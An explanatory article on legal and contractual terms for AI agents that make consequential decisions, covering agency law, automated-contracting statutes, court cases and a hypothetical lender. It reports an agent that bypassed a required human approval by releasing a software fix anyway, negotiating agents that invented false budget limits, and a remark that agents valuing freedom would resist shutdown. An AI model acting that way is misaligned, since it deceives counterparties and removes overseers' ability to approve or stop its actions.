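# Agent-human contracts: information, imputation and control clauses for AI systems that make consequential decisions

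## What is an agent-human contract, and who are the parties?

An agent-human contract is a set of binding terms, agreed between people or organisations, about what an AI agent may do and who is responsible for it. The phrase is not a settled legal term. The agent is the subject of the terms, like a lorry in a hire agreement, not a party to them. Such terms matter most where an agent makes consequential decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as whether someone gets a loan, keeps a job or qualifies for a benefit.

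An AI agent is software, running on an AI model, that selects and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and extends it to drones, robots and agents that other agents create. Legislators tend to use even broader definitions. The Model Law on Automated Contracting is a template for national statutes from the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025). It applies to any "automated system", which means any computer system that can act without a human necessarily reviewing or intervening, including a program that follows fixed rules.

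The provider is the organisation that develops or supplies the agent, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own operations. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. One organisation often fills several of these roles. For example, a bank that builds an agent to run its own loan desk is provider, deployer and principal. The affected person is anyone whose rights, money, work or health the agent's decision changes, and they may not have signed any contract. A job applicant whom an employer's agent screens out has no contract with the company that built the agent, and probably none with the employer.

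### Why software cannot be a party

A party to a contract must be able to owe duties that a court can enforce against it. The law reserves that capacity for legal persons, chiefly humans and companies. According to Blycha and colleagues, no legal system has yet extended it to an AI system in its own right. Their explanation is that legal personality is useful because whoever holds it faces consequences for a breach. A company can pay damages and its directors can face personal liability, but an AI agent owns nothing and cannot be imprisoned.

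In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "remarkable". The position in English law is similar, according to a UK Jurisdiction Taskforce statement reported by Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. The taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, said that an AI system cannot itself bear legal responsibility for harm, but the people and businesses behind it can.

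This could change. The Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, raised the option of granting AI some form of legal personality in a 2025 discussion paper. According to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the commission attributed many of AI's legal difficulties partly to its lack of personality but made no proposal. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the commission doubted any current system was advanced enough, but expected the option to come up more often. Company law may also offer a way around the lack of personality. Blycha and colleagues cite the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that existing American statutes already let a limited liability company bind itself, in its operating agreement, to whatever an algorithm decides. The company would still be the contracting party.

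Every term has to be a duty on a legal person. "The agent shall not refuse a hardship request" binds nobody until some person or organisation promises it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved it, places its duties on the businesses that use the systems. Under one term, each business must set its system's parameters to match those in the contract, and warrants that it has done so. Under another, the businesses can agree which systems are eligible and choose what follows if one business uses an ineligible system: the action falls outside the contract, using the system counts as a breach, or the business that used it bears the legal effects and covers the other side's losses.

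### Four documents, and which of them are contracts

Terms about an agent are usually spread across four documents, and people in the field sometimes call each of these documents a contract.

The supply contract is a legal contract between the provider and the deployer. It is the natural place to settle what the agent is fit for, what the provider must disclose and who bears which losses. It ordinarily applies only to the two companies that signed it.

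The deployer's internal mandate records the scope, limits, duration and grantor of the authority given to the agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that the record must come from the principal's own act of authorisation and that the principal must be able to revoke it. It also warns that, with any such document, what the principal meant may differ from what the agent took on.

Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, calls this record a "delegation contract" and says explicitly that it is not a legal agreement. His example is an agent that handles routine billing queries. At the lowest tier of autonomy, the agent drafts replies and a human sends them. At the middle tier, it may send a standard answer about an invoice if the ledger entry matches and no warning sign appears. At the highest tier, it may close a narrow class of routine cases on its own. The agent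 may never waive a charge, and it must refer any customer who mentions hardship to a human. The workflow's manager owns the contract, legal and risk staff review it, and a senior business owner approves the tier before the agent can change any record. Holmström wants these limits written down because competence at one step is weak evidence of competence at the next, so an organisation should never infer authority from good performance.

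A mandate of this sort is not a contract, because an organisation cannot contract with itself. It may still matter legally, for instance as evidence of what the organisation permitted, or because employees have promised in their own contracts to follow internal rules.

Terms offered to customers or users become a contract once accepted. An online marketplace, for example, can include rules for agents in the terms that every user accepts, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner point out that these rules would then govern dealings between users. Two businesses that trade often can sign a framework agreement to cover all their later automated transactions. Contracts with consumers are harder because the law on unfair terms limits what a business can impose on them, and the two drafters have left consumers out of their first phase.

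Machine-readable rules are rules that software checks while the agent runs. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) turns the ordinary legal idea of delegation into rules for an access-control engine, the component that allows or blocks a request. A rule can limit the agent to some of the delegator's permissions, make authority depend on a condition such as the region, cap the number of times authority may pass from one agent to the next, or require several principals to approve. The paper distinguishes these delegation chains from legal contracts because they are "runtime artifacts" that the engine evaluates continuously.

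Most such rules are not legally binding. Rules written in code can still be contract terms if legal persons agree to them. Under article 6 of the UNCITRAL text, a court may not deny a contract validity solely because its terms are in computer code. Two companies that adopt a set of access rules as the terms of their dealings may well have made a contract, but a company that configures its own access rules has not, because no one else has agreed to them.

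### What computer scientists mean by an agent contract

In computer science, the word "contract" has a separate history. Under the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, one program announced a task, other programs bid for it, and the first program awarded it to a bidder. "Contract" was a metaphor for that award. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) extends the metaphor from allocating tasks to limiting resources. It opens with an incident from late 2025 in which two of an engineering team's four agents kept asking each other for clarification in a loop that lasted eleven days and cost $47,000.

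Their remedy is a formal object with seven elements, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). Most of the examples below are theirs.

| Element | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, input | The form and validity of what the agent receives | A code repository and the number of a proposed change |
| O, output | The form and minimum quality of what it delivers | A summary, a list of issues and a verdict, with 80% of issues correctly identified |
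| S, skills | The tools and knowledge the agent may use | A data-analysis agent may not call payment services |
| R, resources | A budget for each thing the agent consumes | 100,000 tokens (units of text), 50 calls to outside services, $5 of external cost |
| T, time | A start and a maximum duration | Two hours from activation |
| Φ, success | Weighted conditions for fulfilment | Every item processed; accuracy above 95% |
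| Ψ, termination | Events that end the contract whether or not it succeeded | A spent budget, an expired term, a cancellation or a fatal error |

The budget rule requires that consumption of each resource, cᵢ, stay at or below its limit, bᵢ. Each condition φᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the contract is fulfilled once the weights of the satisfied conditions add up to at least a threshold θ. Suppose a designer gives 0.5 to "decision issued", 0.3 to "accuracy check passed" and 0.2 to "human has reviewed", with θ at 0.8. The agent can then fulfil the contract without human review, because the first two conditions add up to 0.8. A designer can prevent that by setting θ to 1, but the formula does not require this.

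A contract moves from drafted to active and then ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. When an agent hands work to other agents, their combined budgets may not exceed what the parent agent has. In Ye and Tan's experiments, the framework cut token use in iterative workflows by 90%, and no delegated budget exceeded its parent's.

None of the seven elements identifies a person. The tuple has no place for who granted the authority, who answers when the output harms somebody, or what remedy is available. Ye and Tan write that the lifecycle "ensures clear accountability", but the accountability they describe is that every contract reaches one definite end state that an auditor can log. They say they rely on automatic termination because most agents exist for a single task and then vanish, leaving nothing to sanction. Termination is a good way to stop runaway spending, but it does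 not help a person whom the agent wrongly turned down while well within its budget.

### Delegation, collaboration and the Agent Workforce Mandate

Some technical work comes closer to the legal idea. In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish delegation contracts from collaboration contracts. A delegation contract sets how much discretion an agent may exercise for one principal. A collaboration contract sets what independently accountable parties owe one another and how they deal with breach, amendment and dispute. Changing one does not necessarily change the other. If a company withdraws its agent's authority to buy after the agent has placed a valid order, the agent cannot place more orders, but the company still owes what it agreed to pay. Similarly, a supplier's promise to deliver does not give the customer's agent any rights inside the supplier's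 systems.

*Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, applies the idea to industrial purchasing. In its example, a buyer wants 100 units and a supplier can offer 90. Their agents negotiate with each other and with a haulier's agent, but an agent's "accept" in conversation creates no obligation. Duties arise only when each enterprise has confirmed the same version of the same text, which software verifies by comparing a digital fingerprint of the content.

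Blycha and colleagues proposed the Agent Workforce Mandate in November 2026 to give the internal mandate a legal form. They start from the employment contract, which defines a worker's authorised conduct and the terms on which the job ends. An agent cannot sign one, so the organisation responsible for the agent executes the mandate instead. The agent is the subject of the document and has access to it, but is not a party. The mandate records the scope of authorised work, an escalation path and the authorised way to decommission the agent. Part of it is machine-readable, so that software can check each action before it happens. If an action falls outside the recorded scope, or its classification is unclear, the software refers it to a designated person rather than simply blocking it.

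Like any internal document, such a mandate gives outsiders no claim on its own. The proposal therefore adds a contract between the organisations whose agents meet. That contract can record, as a condition of the relationship, that a mandate exists and limits the agent. The other side then has recourse if the statement is untrue, even though it may never see the mandate's contents. This is still a design, and simulations to test it are under way. Its proposers concede that they have not settled how a mandate's written scope would fit with agency law, under which unwritten authority may also bind a principal.

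### Three kinds of clause

An information clause specifies who must tell whom what about the agent and its decisions, and when. A provider might promise to warn the deployer before it changes the underlying model, and a deployer might promise to tell customers when an agent has decided their case. The provider's warning matters because Holmström wants organisations to re-approve an agent's authority after each model update, and they can hardly do that if they don't know about the update.

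An imputation clause determines who the agent's actions are legally attributed to. Under article 7 of UNCITRAL's text, the parties to a contract may agree on their own procedure for attributing an action. If they have not, it is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. Imputation is a legal question, whereas tracing is the factual work of reconstructing from records which grants of authority led to an action. A company can be bound by an act it cannot trace, and even a perfect trace may not establish who is liable.

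A control clause limits what the agent may do, or reserves for humans the power to approve, stop, reverse or withdraw. The ban on waiving charges in the billing example would be a control clause if the deployer had promised it to someone. Because drafters cannot foresee every situation an agent will face, many control clauses specify who decides when something unexpected happens.

### A lender, two agents and a borrower

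In a hypothetical case, a lender buys an agent from a provider and deploys it to decide requests for relief on loan payments, such as a pause of some months after a drop in income. The lender is both the deployer and the principal. Its board has authorised a credit manager to decide such requests up to $10,000 per loan, and she issues the mandate under which the agent decides them within that limit. If her authority includes delegating the decision, she is the accountable person, meaning the named human, or holder of a named role, who had authority to delegate it and must answer for it.

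All four documents are present. The lender has a supply contract with the provider and a mandate in its own files. Its borrowers have accepted its loan terms. An access-control engine checks the agent's actions against the $10,000 limit.

A borrower asks to defer $6,000 in payments. To verify her income, the lender's agent calls a second agent, which another company operates. The delegation chain runs from the board to the credit manager, to the lender's agent, and then to an agent the manager has never heard of. The second agent works under a technical contract of Ye and Tan's type. It uses 12 of its 50 permitted calls, returns a figure in the correct format and ends in the state "fulfilled". But the figure is wrong, because it comes from payroll data that predates a cut in the borrower's hours. Relying on that figure, the lender's agent refuses her request, acting within its mandate and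 without a human seeing the case. She has a contract with the lender but not with the provider or the company that operates the second agent.

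## Who answers for an AI agent's act when no contract settles it?

If none of the lender's four documents settles whose act the refusal was, the general law determines it. An imputation clause would have either confirmed or changed that result. Much of the general law here predates AI agents. It comes from the law of agency, which developed for human representatives, and from statutes on electronic contracts, some of which legislators wrote with online shops and automatic reordering in mind.

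### How a human agent binds a principal

Agency law governs people who act on someone else's behalf. The usual American reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law published by the American Law Institute in 2006. It defines agency as a relationship in which a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. An outsider who deals with the agent, usually called the third party, mainly needs to know whether the agent had authority. If the agent did, and the third party knew who the principal was, the third party's contract is with the principal.

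Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and whatever else the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who, at three in the afternoon, tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although others would have charged $100 or $75. Because the matter was urgent and the manager gave no instructions about cost, the assistant probably had authority to spend the $150, and the manager would have to reimburse it.

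Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent's act binds the principal if the principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has authority, even if private instructions forbade the act. Suppose the lender's website presents its agent as the place to settle relief requests, and the agent grants a borrower a $12,000 deferral. The $10,000 cap in the internal mandate may not help the lender against a borrower who had no way of knowing about it. Gervais and Nay (2026) apply the doctrine to AI agents in this way in *The Phantom Agent*, a paper from CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics. They argue that if a firm could disown a commitment because "the AI went too far", nobody could safely rely on what a firm's agent agreed to.

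A principal who learns the material facts of an unauthorised act and then accepts it, in words or by keeping the benefit, ratifies it and is in the same position as if they had authorised it beforehand. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner whose software quoted customers the wrong prices and who honoured them. If the software had no authority to quote those prices, honouring them looks much like ratification. The doctrine may be harder to use against a company whose agent makes thousands of decisions a day, since the company can keep the benefits without any human there knowing the facts.

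*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that, by default, an agent cannot appoint a subagent unless it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or it cannot reach the principal in an emergency and must act to protect the principal's interests. The appointing agent then answers to the principal for what the subagent does. In the lender's case, checking a borrower's income was no emergency, so the agent's authority to appoint a subagent would depend on whether the credit manager had accepted, expressly or through the lender's usual practice, that her agent would call outside services. The company behind the second agent might also be an ordinary supplier of information rather than a subagent. The Restatement acknowledges that this distinction is often unclear even among humans.

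### Why software fits these rules badly

According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. Programs are, "at present", "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt points out that "at present" leaves room for change, and that the comment cites only one article in support and omits earlier opposing scholarship. He still describes the comment's position as the apparent consensus.

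Agency law is hard to apply to AI agents, partly because agency requires consent from both sides. Desai and Riedl observe that software cannot consent to anything, because somebody builds it and somebody, often a different person, runs it. Actual authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and Kolt notes that working out what an AI agent "believes" is difficult and controversial. A court could instead ask what a reasonable human would have understood from the same instructions, which would be a workable test but a new one.

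Another reason is that nobody can enforce an agent's duties against software. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and one who breaks those duties may have to return money, lose pay or face punitive damages. The threat of these penalties is much of what keeps human agents to their duties, but software does not respond to it as a person would. Developers could try to build agents that value money or their own freedom, but Kolt thinks this would probably backfire. An agent with its own finances to protect would have a conflict of interest with its user, and an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

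An AI agent's inability to pay matters most to third parties, because agency law makes the agent personally liable in several situations. A human agent who conceals that there is a principal becomes a party to the contract, and one who claims authority that he or she lacks is ordinarily liable to the third party. If an AI agent exceeds both its actual and its apparent authority, the principal can say that the act was unauthorised, and the third party bears the loss because the software has no money. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who argues that agency law stops being useful where an AI system's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble.

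If the agent is only an instrument, this gap does not arise, because a tool has no authority to exceed and its user is answerable for whatever it produces. However, users may then be answerable for results that no one could have predicted. Legislators who have dealt with automated contracts have mostly started from the instrument view and then considered how far to soften it.

### What the automated-contracting statutes settle

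In the United States, the basic text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Section 14 covers "electronic agents", the Act's term for programs that start or answer transactions without a human reviewing each step. Despite the name, the drafters regarded these programs as tools of the people who use them. Under Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, two electronic agents can form a contract between their users "even if no individual was aware of" what the programs did or agreed. An electronic agent can also contract with a human, for instance when the human clicks a button knowing that this will complete a purchase. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

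Under Section 14, therefore, a contract can exist even if no human knew about it. The section doesn't settle whose contract it is when the agent does something its user never wanted. Gervais and Nay argue that the user supplied the necessary intention by deciding to deploy the system for transactions. They rely on contract law's general focus on outward conduct. In *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he was joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have seemed serious to a reasonable buyer.

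Section 15C of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act 1999 is narrower. A contract that an automated message system forms with a person, or with another such system, is not invalid, void or unenforceable solely because no human reviewed or intervened in each action or the resulting contract. The section has no rule on attribution or surprising results, so the general law still governs both.

UNCITRAL's model law covers both. Its default rule attributes an action to the person who uses the system, and the official guide lists facts that may help to identify that person: who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters, who benefited, what kind of contract it was, and what the parties or their trade usually do. The first three point to the lender, which deployed the agent, set its limits and stood to gain from fewer deferrals. The user need not know about the individual operation.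 UNCITRAL intends the rule to separate people from the system, so that nobody can attribute an action to the software itself.

Attribution under the model law only identifies the person behind an output and leaves liability to other law. It does not affect any claim that the user may have against the company that designed or operates the system. According to the guide, earlier UNCITRAL texts were written on the assumption that the parties programmed or ran their own systems, while the model law is designed for parties who rent systems from others and have little control over how they work.

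Article 7 also provides that nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. Any relief comes from the ordinary law of mistake or from article 8, which is optional for states. Under article 8, the other side may not rely on an automated action if the party to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it, and the other side knew, or ought to have known, that this party did not expect it.

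If a seller's agent offers a $40,000 machine for $400, a buyer who sees the price and orders ten could hardly enforce the deal. If the price were $34,000, the buyer would have no reason to suspect anything, and the seller would have to deliver at a price it never approved. The parties can also agree to exclude article 8, which is a reason to read an agent's trading terms closely.

While preparing the model law, the delegates considered a rule for establishing a person's state of mind when a machine acted for that person. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. The delegates dropped the idea and left judges to decide the question, which Singapore's courts had already faced.

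### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to apply the law of mistake to trades that no human made. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through an algorithm. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems left its market with very few orders. The exchange's software then treated some customers' loans as under-secured and automatically closed their positions. Almost the only offers available came from B2C2's algorithm, whose programmer had set a fallback price of ten bitcoin per ether for times when the market had too few orders to calculate a price. The trades went through at about 250 times the going rate and gave B2C2 more than 3,000 bitcoin.

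Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its own terms described a filled order as irreversible. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were void because its customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. No human on either side knew of the trades as they happened, so the majority looked to the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. It asked whether he had written the program knowing that only a mistaken person would ever accept the fallback price, and intending to profit from the mistake. It held that he had not, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

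Jonathan Mance, an English judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the prices, and he concluded that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Article 8 of the model law is arguably closer to Mance's view, because it covers a party who *ought* to have known of the other's surprise. But article 8 does not apply if the parties agreed otherwise, and B2C2 could have argued that they did so in the term on irreversible orders.

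The majority's test also depended on the kind of program involved. B2C2's algorithm was deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same output), so the programmer's thoughts were a fair guide to what it would do. When an agent runs on a language model, the provider trained the model and an employee of the deployer wrote some instructions, but perhaps neither ever thought about the price the agent eventually offered. The trial judge expressly left such systems for a later case. A test based on the programmer's knowledge could work badly there, because the less anyone thinks in advance about what an agent might do, the less knowledge a court can find.

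### An airline's chatbot and a vendor of hiring software

*Moffatt v Air Canada* was a claim about bad information from a chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Another page of the same website gave the opposite rule. According to Desai and Riedl, the airline's main defence was that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

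The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, held the company responsible for the information there. It did not analyse the chatbot's authority. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The airline had to pay him about C$650 plus interest and fees. A small-claims decision like this does not bind other courts. It also rested on the airline's own carelessness, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence.

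*Mobley v Workday* concerns whether a vendor can be liable for what its system does when a customer uses it. Workday sells software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, who says that employers using it rejected him more than a hundred times, alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. The federal statutes he relies on define employers to include their agents. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed his case to proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting candidates. The judge saw no good reason to distinguish between software and human decision-makers, since doing so could gut the discrimination laws.

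Accounts of the case often leave unclear whether the agent was Workday or its software. Frankfurt Kurnit writes both that Workday could be liable as an agent and that its AI tools could function as one. Only the first reading fits the ruling and ordinary agency law, since Workday is a legal person and its software is not. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The reasoning about agency also depends on the wording of employment statutes, so a credit applicant could not simply rely on it.

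A claimant can also pursue a provider through product liability. American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so a claimant had to prove that a human had been negligent. Gervais and Nay see this changing. They cite *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful-death claim against a chatbot company, as an example of courts assessing such systems by product design and foreseeable use.

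### Laws against blaming the machine

Air Canada's argument would now fail in California. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove every element of the claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. If the borrower sued under Californian law, the lender could not argue that its agent refused her of its own accord, but it could still argue that the company that supplied the old payroll data was at fault.

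The law firm commentary *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar lesson from *The Phantom Agent* for civil litigation generally, concluding that autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility. UNCITRAL's article 10 has much the same effect within contract law. It does not excuse a party that breaks a legal rule solely because an automated system did the work, and the guide extends this to a failure to perform a binding contract.

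In English law, vicarious liability makes an employer answer for an employee's wrong even if the employer was not at fault, but it requires another legal person who committed the wrong. Software is not a legal person, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view is that an AI system cannot itself be responsible, so an employer would not be vicariously liable for the agent's own error. If an employee negligently relies on an agent, the employer can be vicariously liable for the employee. If the agent errs and no employee did anything wrong, the claimant has to show that the business itself was careless, for example in choosing, testing or supervising the agent, or find some other basis of liability.

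### Where these accounts disagree

Everyone cited here accepts that the software itself pays nothing, but there is less agreement on whether agency law helps to identify the person who does. Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" without claiming that it applies directly, arguing that agency lawyers have already worked through many of the problems. For example, a user might tell an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which site to use, which customers to approach or what sales methods are acceptable. Human agents often receive vague instructions, and the law requires them to infer reasonably what the principal wants and sometimes to ask for clarification. It also requires them to pass on material facts and to put the principal's interests first, which Kolt thinks is a useful standard for AI agents built by companies with commercial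 interests of their own.

Desai and Riedl also treat agency law as a list of problems to solve, but they doubt that rules designed to discipline humans are the right solution. A human agent can easily fail to report to the principal as required, while software has little room to disobey. Software can also tell a third party exactly who the principal is and how far the authority extends, where agency law has to rely on the human agent's honesty. Much of this happens through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs make requests of one another. An agent can't order a thousand pizzas unless the seller's systems accept the order. They concede that computer science has no good equivalent of the duty of loyalty, and want developers to train agents to respect it.

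Their argument is convincing for runaway purchases but weaker for ordinary errors. In the lender's case, every interface worked, but the agent refused the borrower because of a wrong figure. Better engineering makes some disputes rarer, but someone still has to bear the loss in those that remain.

Defenders of the instrument view reject even an analogy to agency law. Kolt cites Shawn Bayern, who argues that agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to unexpected behaviour by algorithms. The choice matters in practice when an agent exceeds its instructions, because a user who counts as a principal can argue lack of authority as well as relying on the law of mistake, which is all that a user operating a tool has. Kolt mentions a possible compromise, in which the case for agency rules grows stronger as the agent becomes more autonomous. Chesterman's objection applies fully to this compromise,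 since the most autonomous agents are the most likely to exceed their authority.

The effect of an agent's autonomy on its principal's liability is also disputed. Gervais and Nay argue that autonomy increases liability, because someone who delegates broad discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it. In their experiment, two AI agents negotiated software licences in 100 sessions, all of which ended in agreement. The agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. A principal is generally bound by misrepresentations within an agent's authority, so on this view the deployer would be liable for such bluffs. The experiment only modestly supports the legal claim. An AI coding tool designed it, ran it and did the initial evaluation with little human steering, and the results show that bluffing is foreseeable but not who should be liable for it.

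Kolt quotes another scholar, Matthew Oliver, who fears the opposite result. Because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on control, operators might escape liability by failing to control their agents. Gervais and Nay would avoid this by applying employers' liability directly to AI agents and letting a broad system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) define a broad scope of employment. English law is an obstacle to that solution because it requires a human or corporate wrongdoer.

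They also differ on foreseeability. AB 316 keeps lack of foreseeability as a defence, and article 8 protects a party who could not have expected the action, at least against a counterparty who should have realised this. Kolt is unsure that a foreseeability limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. If courts apply the limit generously, defendants may avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the act in many of the cases where they would once have blamed the AI.

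Finally, the sources point to different defendants. UNCITRAL attributes the act to the user and leaves the provider's liability to other law. The court in *Mobley* was willing to consider a claim against the vendor rather than only the employers. Kolt would ask who was best placed to prevent the harm and who has the means to repair it, which could be the user, the provider or both. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for accidents and other wrongs, starts from the premise that existing frameworks are breaking down because user, developer and system all shape what the agent does. Gervais and Nay believe that existing doctrines can already resolve most of these questions. This disagreement gives the lender and its provider a good reason to agree on who bears which loss. The borrower has no contract with the provider, however, and their agreement may give her no claim against the provider.

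## How can a contract assign an agent's acts to an organisation and a named person?

The lender can settle many of these questions in advance by putting imputation clauses in its contracts with the provider and with the company that operates the second agent. Such clauses are hard to draft, partly because "responsible" can mean having caused an outcome, being legally bound by it, having to pay for it, or having to explain it.

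In the lender's case, the answer differs with each meaning. An outdated payroll figure and the agent's reliance on it caused the refusal, but the refusal counts as the lender's act. The provider may owe the lender part of its loss. The credit manager may have to explain to the board why she let an agent decide such cases.

A clause cannot assign causation, because that is a question of fact. At most, the parties can agree on how to prove it, for instance by treating a particular log as accurate unless someone shows otherwise. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whoever receives an output and acts on it is causally responsible for doing so, since the recipient could have rejected it. On this view, the lender's agent could have rejected the payroll figure, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible. A court might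 still find that the company that supplied the figure contributed to the loss.

Contracts are better suited to assigning legal effect and payment. An August 2026 article in Solicitors Journal explains that a company can agree to be liable for an agent's acts and adjust how far that liability extends, although this does little for victims outside the contract. A contract can also give one person a duty to explain, but that does not release anyone else. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has told banks that their boards and senior managers "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". The Solicitors Journal article adds that accountability to a regulator does not necessarily determine who is legally liable.

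### Attributing the agent's acts

The core of an imputation clause might read: "Any action taken under the agent's credentials counts as the deployer's action." Credentials are the keys, accounts and certificates that other systems use to recognise the agent. This wording is convenient for the other party, which can check credentials but cannot see who configured the agent or what its mandate contains.

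The draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner instead assigns the legal effects of a system's action to the business that uses the system, if that business would otherwise have taken the action itself. When a buyer and seller both use a marketplace's agent, this condition makes the buyer answerable for the order and the seller for the acceptance. A clause based on credentials avoids arguments about who was using the system, but it needs an exception for theft, or the deployer would answer for whatever a thief did with a stolen key. One solution is to bind the deployer until it reports the theft, unless the other side already had reason to suspect it.

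The word "action" is also worth copying from the model law. According to its official guide, UNCITRAL avoided "decision" in the article on legal recognition because the word might suggest that software has a will of its own. "Action" is broad enough to cover a refusal, and the guide's examples include rejecting an insurance claim. A clause covering only "transactions" or "commitments" could miss the lender's refusal of relief, which is neither.

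Attributing an agent's acts to an organisation does not give the agent permission to enter other people's systems. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* discusses *Amazon v Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI shopping agent. At the preliminary injunction stage, the court treated Amazon's express ban on automated access as controlling and indicated that access could be unauthorised even if the user had directed it. A deployer that accepts its agent's acts as its own may also be accepting responsibility for unlawful access.

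### Acts beyond the mandate

An agent can often do more than its mandate allows. Bristows' *Contracting for agentic AI and AI procurement* advises customers to cover cases where the system acts within its technical permissions but outside the scope they intended. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a real example. An agent had fixed a bug in a company's software, but the head of engineering, who had to approve the change, was off work in another time zone. The agent found a workaround and released the fix anyway.

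The strictest approach makes whoever deploys an agent responsible for all its actions and errors. Terms of use from the bank Chase, quoted in PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk*, do this even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". This protects the bank well, since it cannot check what the agent was authorised to do.

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner let businesses agree on an exception for "unexpected outcomes", and the definition of that term can decide who pays. Suppose the lender's contract with the verification company allows 500 income checks a day, and the lender's agent orders 20,000 in one night. If an unexpected outcome is anything outside the contract's limits, the order qualifies. If it is anything that departs from the user's settings, the order may not qualify, because an employee of the lender might have entered a limit of 50,000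 by mistake. If the test is reasonable expectations, the parties could argue about whether an agent of this kind was likely to behave that way.

The drafters offer four versions of what happens next:

- The lender is not bound by the order.
- The lender may object promptly, but needs the verification company's agreement to escape.
- The lender is not bound but must promptly give notice, and it may keep the order if it prefers.
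- The lender escapes only if it gives notice promptly, and otherwise remains bound.

The version that lets the lender keep the order favours the lender, which could keep an accidental bargain and reject an accidental overpayment. The other side's main protection is the word "promptly". The parties would do better to set a deadline that matches how often a human checks the agent's work. In IMDA's example, a company whose staff review its agent's purchases once a week negotiates a right to reverse them within a week.

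Exceptions like these should still apply in a country that adopts the model law, but only between the businesses that agreed to them. They would not release the lender from a $12,000 deferral that its agent had granted to a borrower. The exceptions seem to conflict with article 7, which does not let a party deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, but UNCITRAL's guide explains that the law is not intended to displace the parties' own agreement about automated systems in their dealings.

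### Whose knowledge counts

Suppose the borrower had written in her request that her employer had cut her hours, and the lender's agent had processed the request but no employee had read it. It would be unclear whether the lender knew about the cut.

The lawyers and officials whom IMDA consulted saw little difficulty when an agent follows its instructions, since a court can look through the agent to the person who gave them. The discussion paper warns that when an agent departs from its instructions, *Quoine*'s focus on the programmer's state of mind may not be suitable, and a company in control of the agent could disclaim liability on the ground that the agent behaved unexpectedly.

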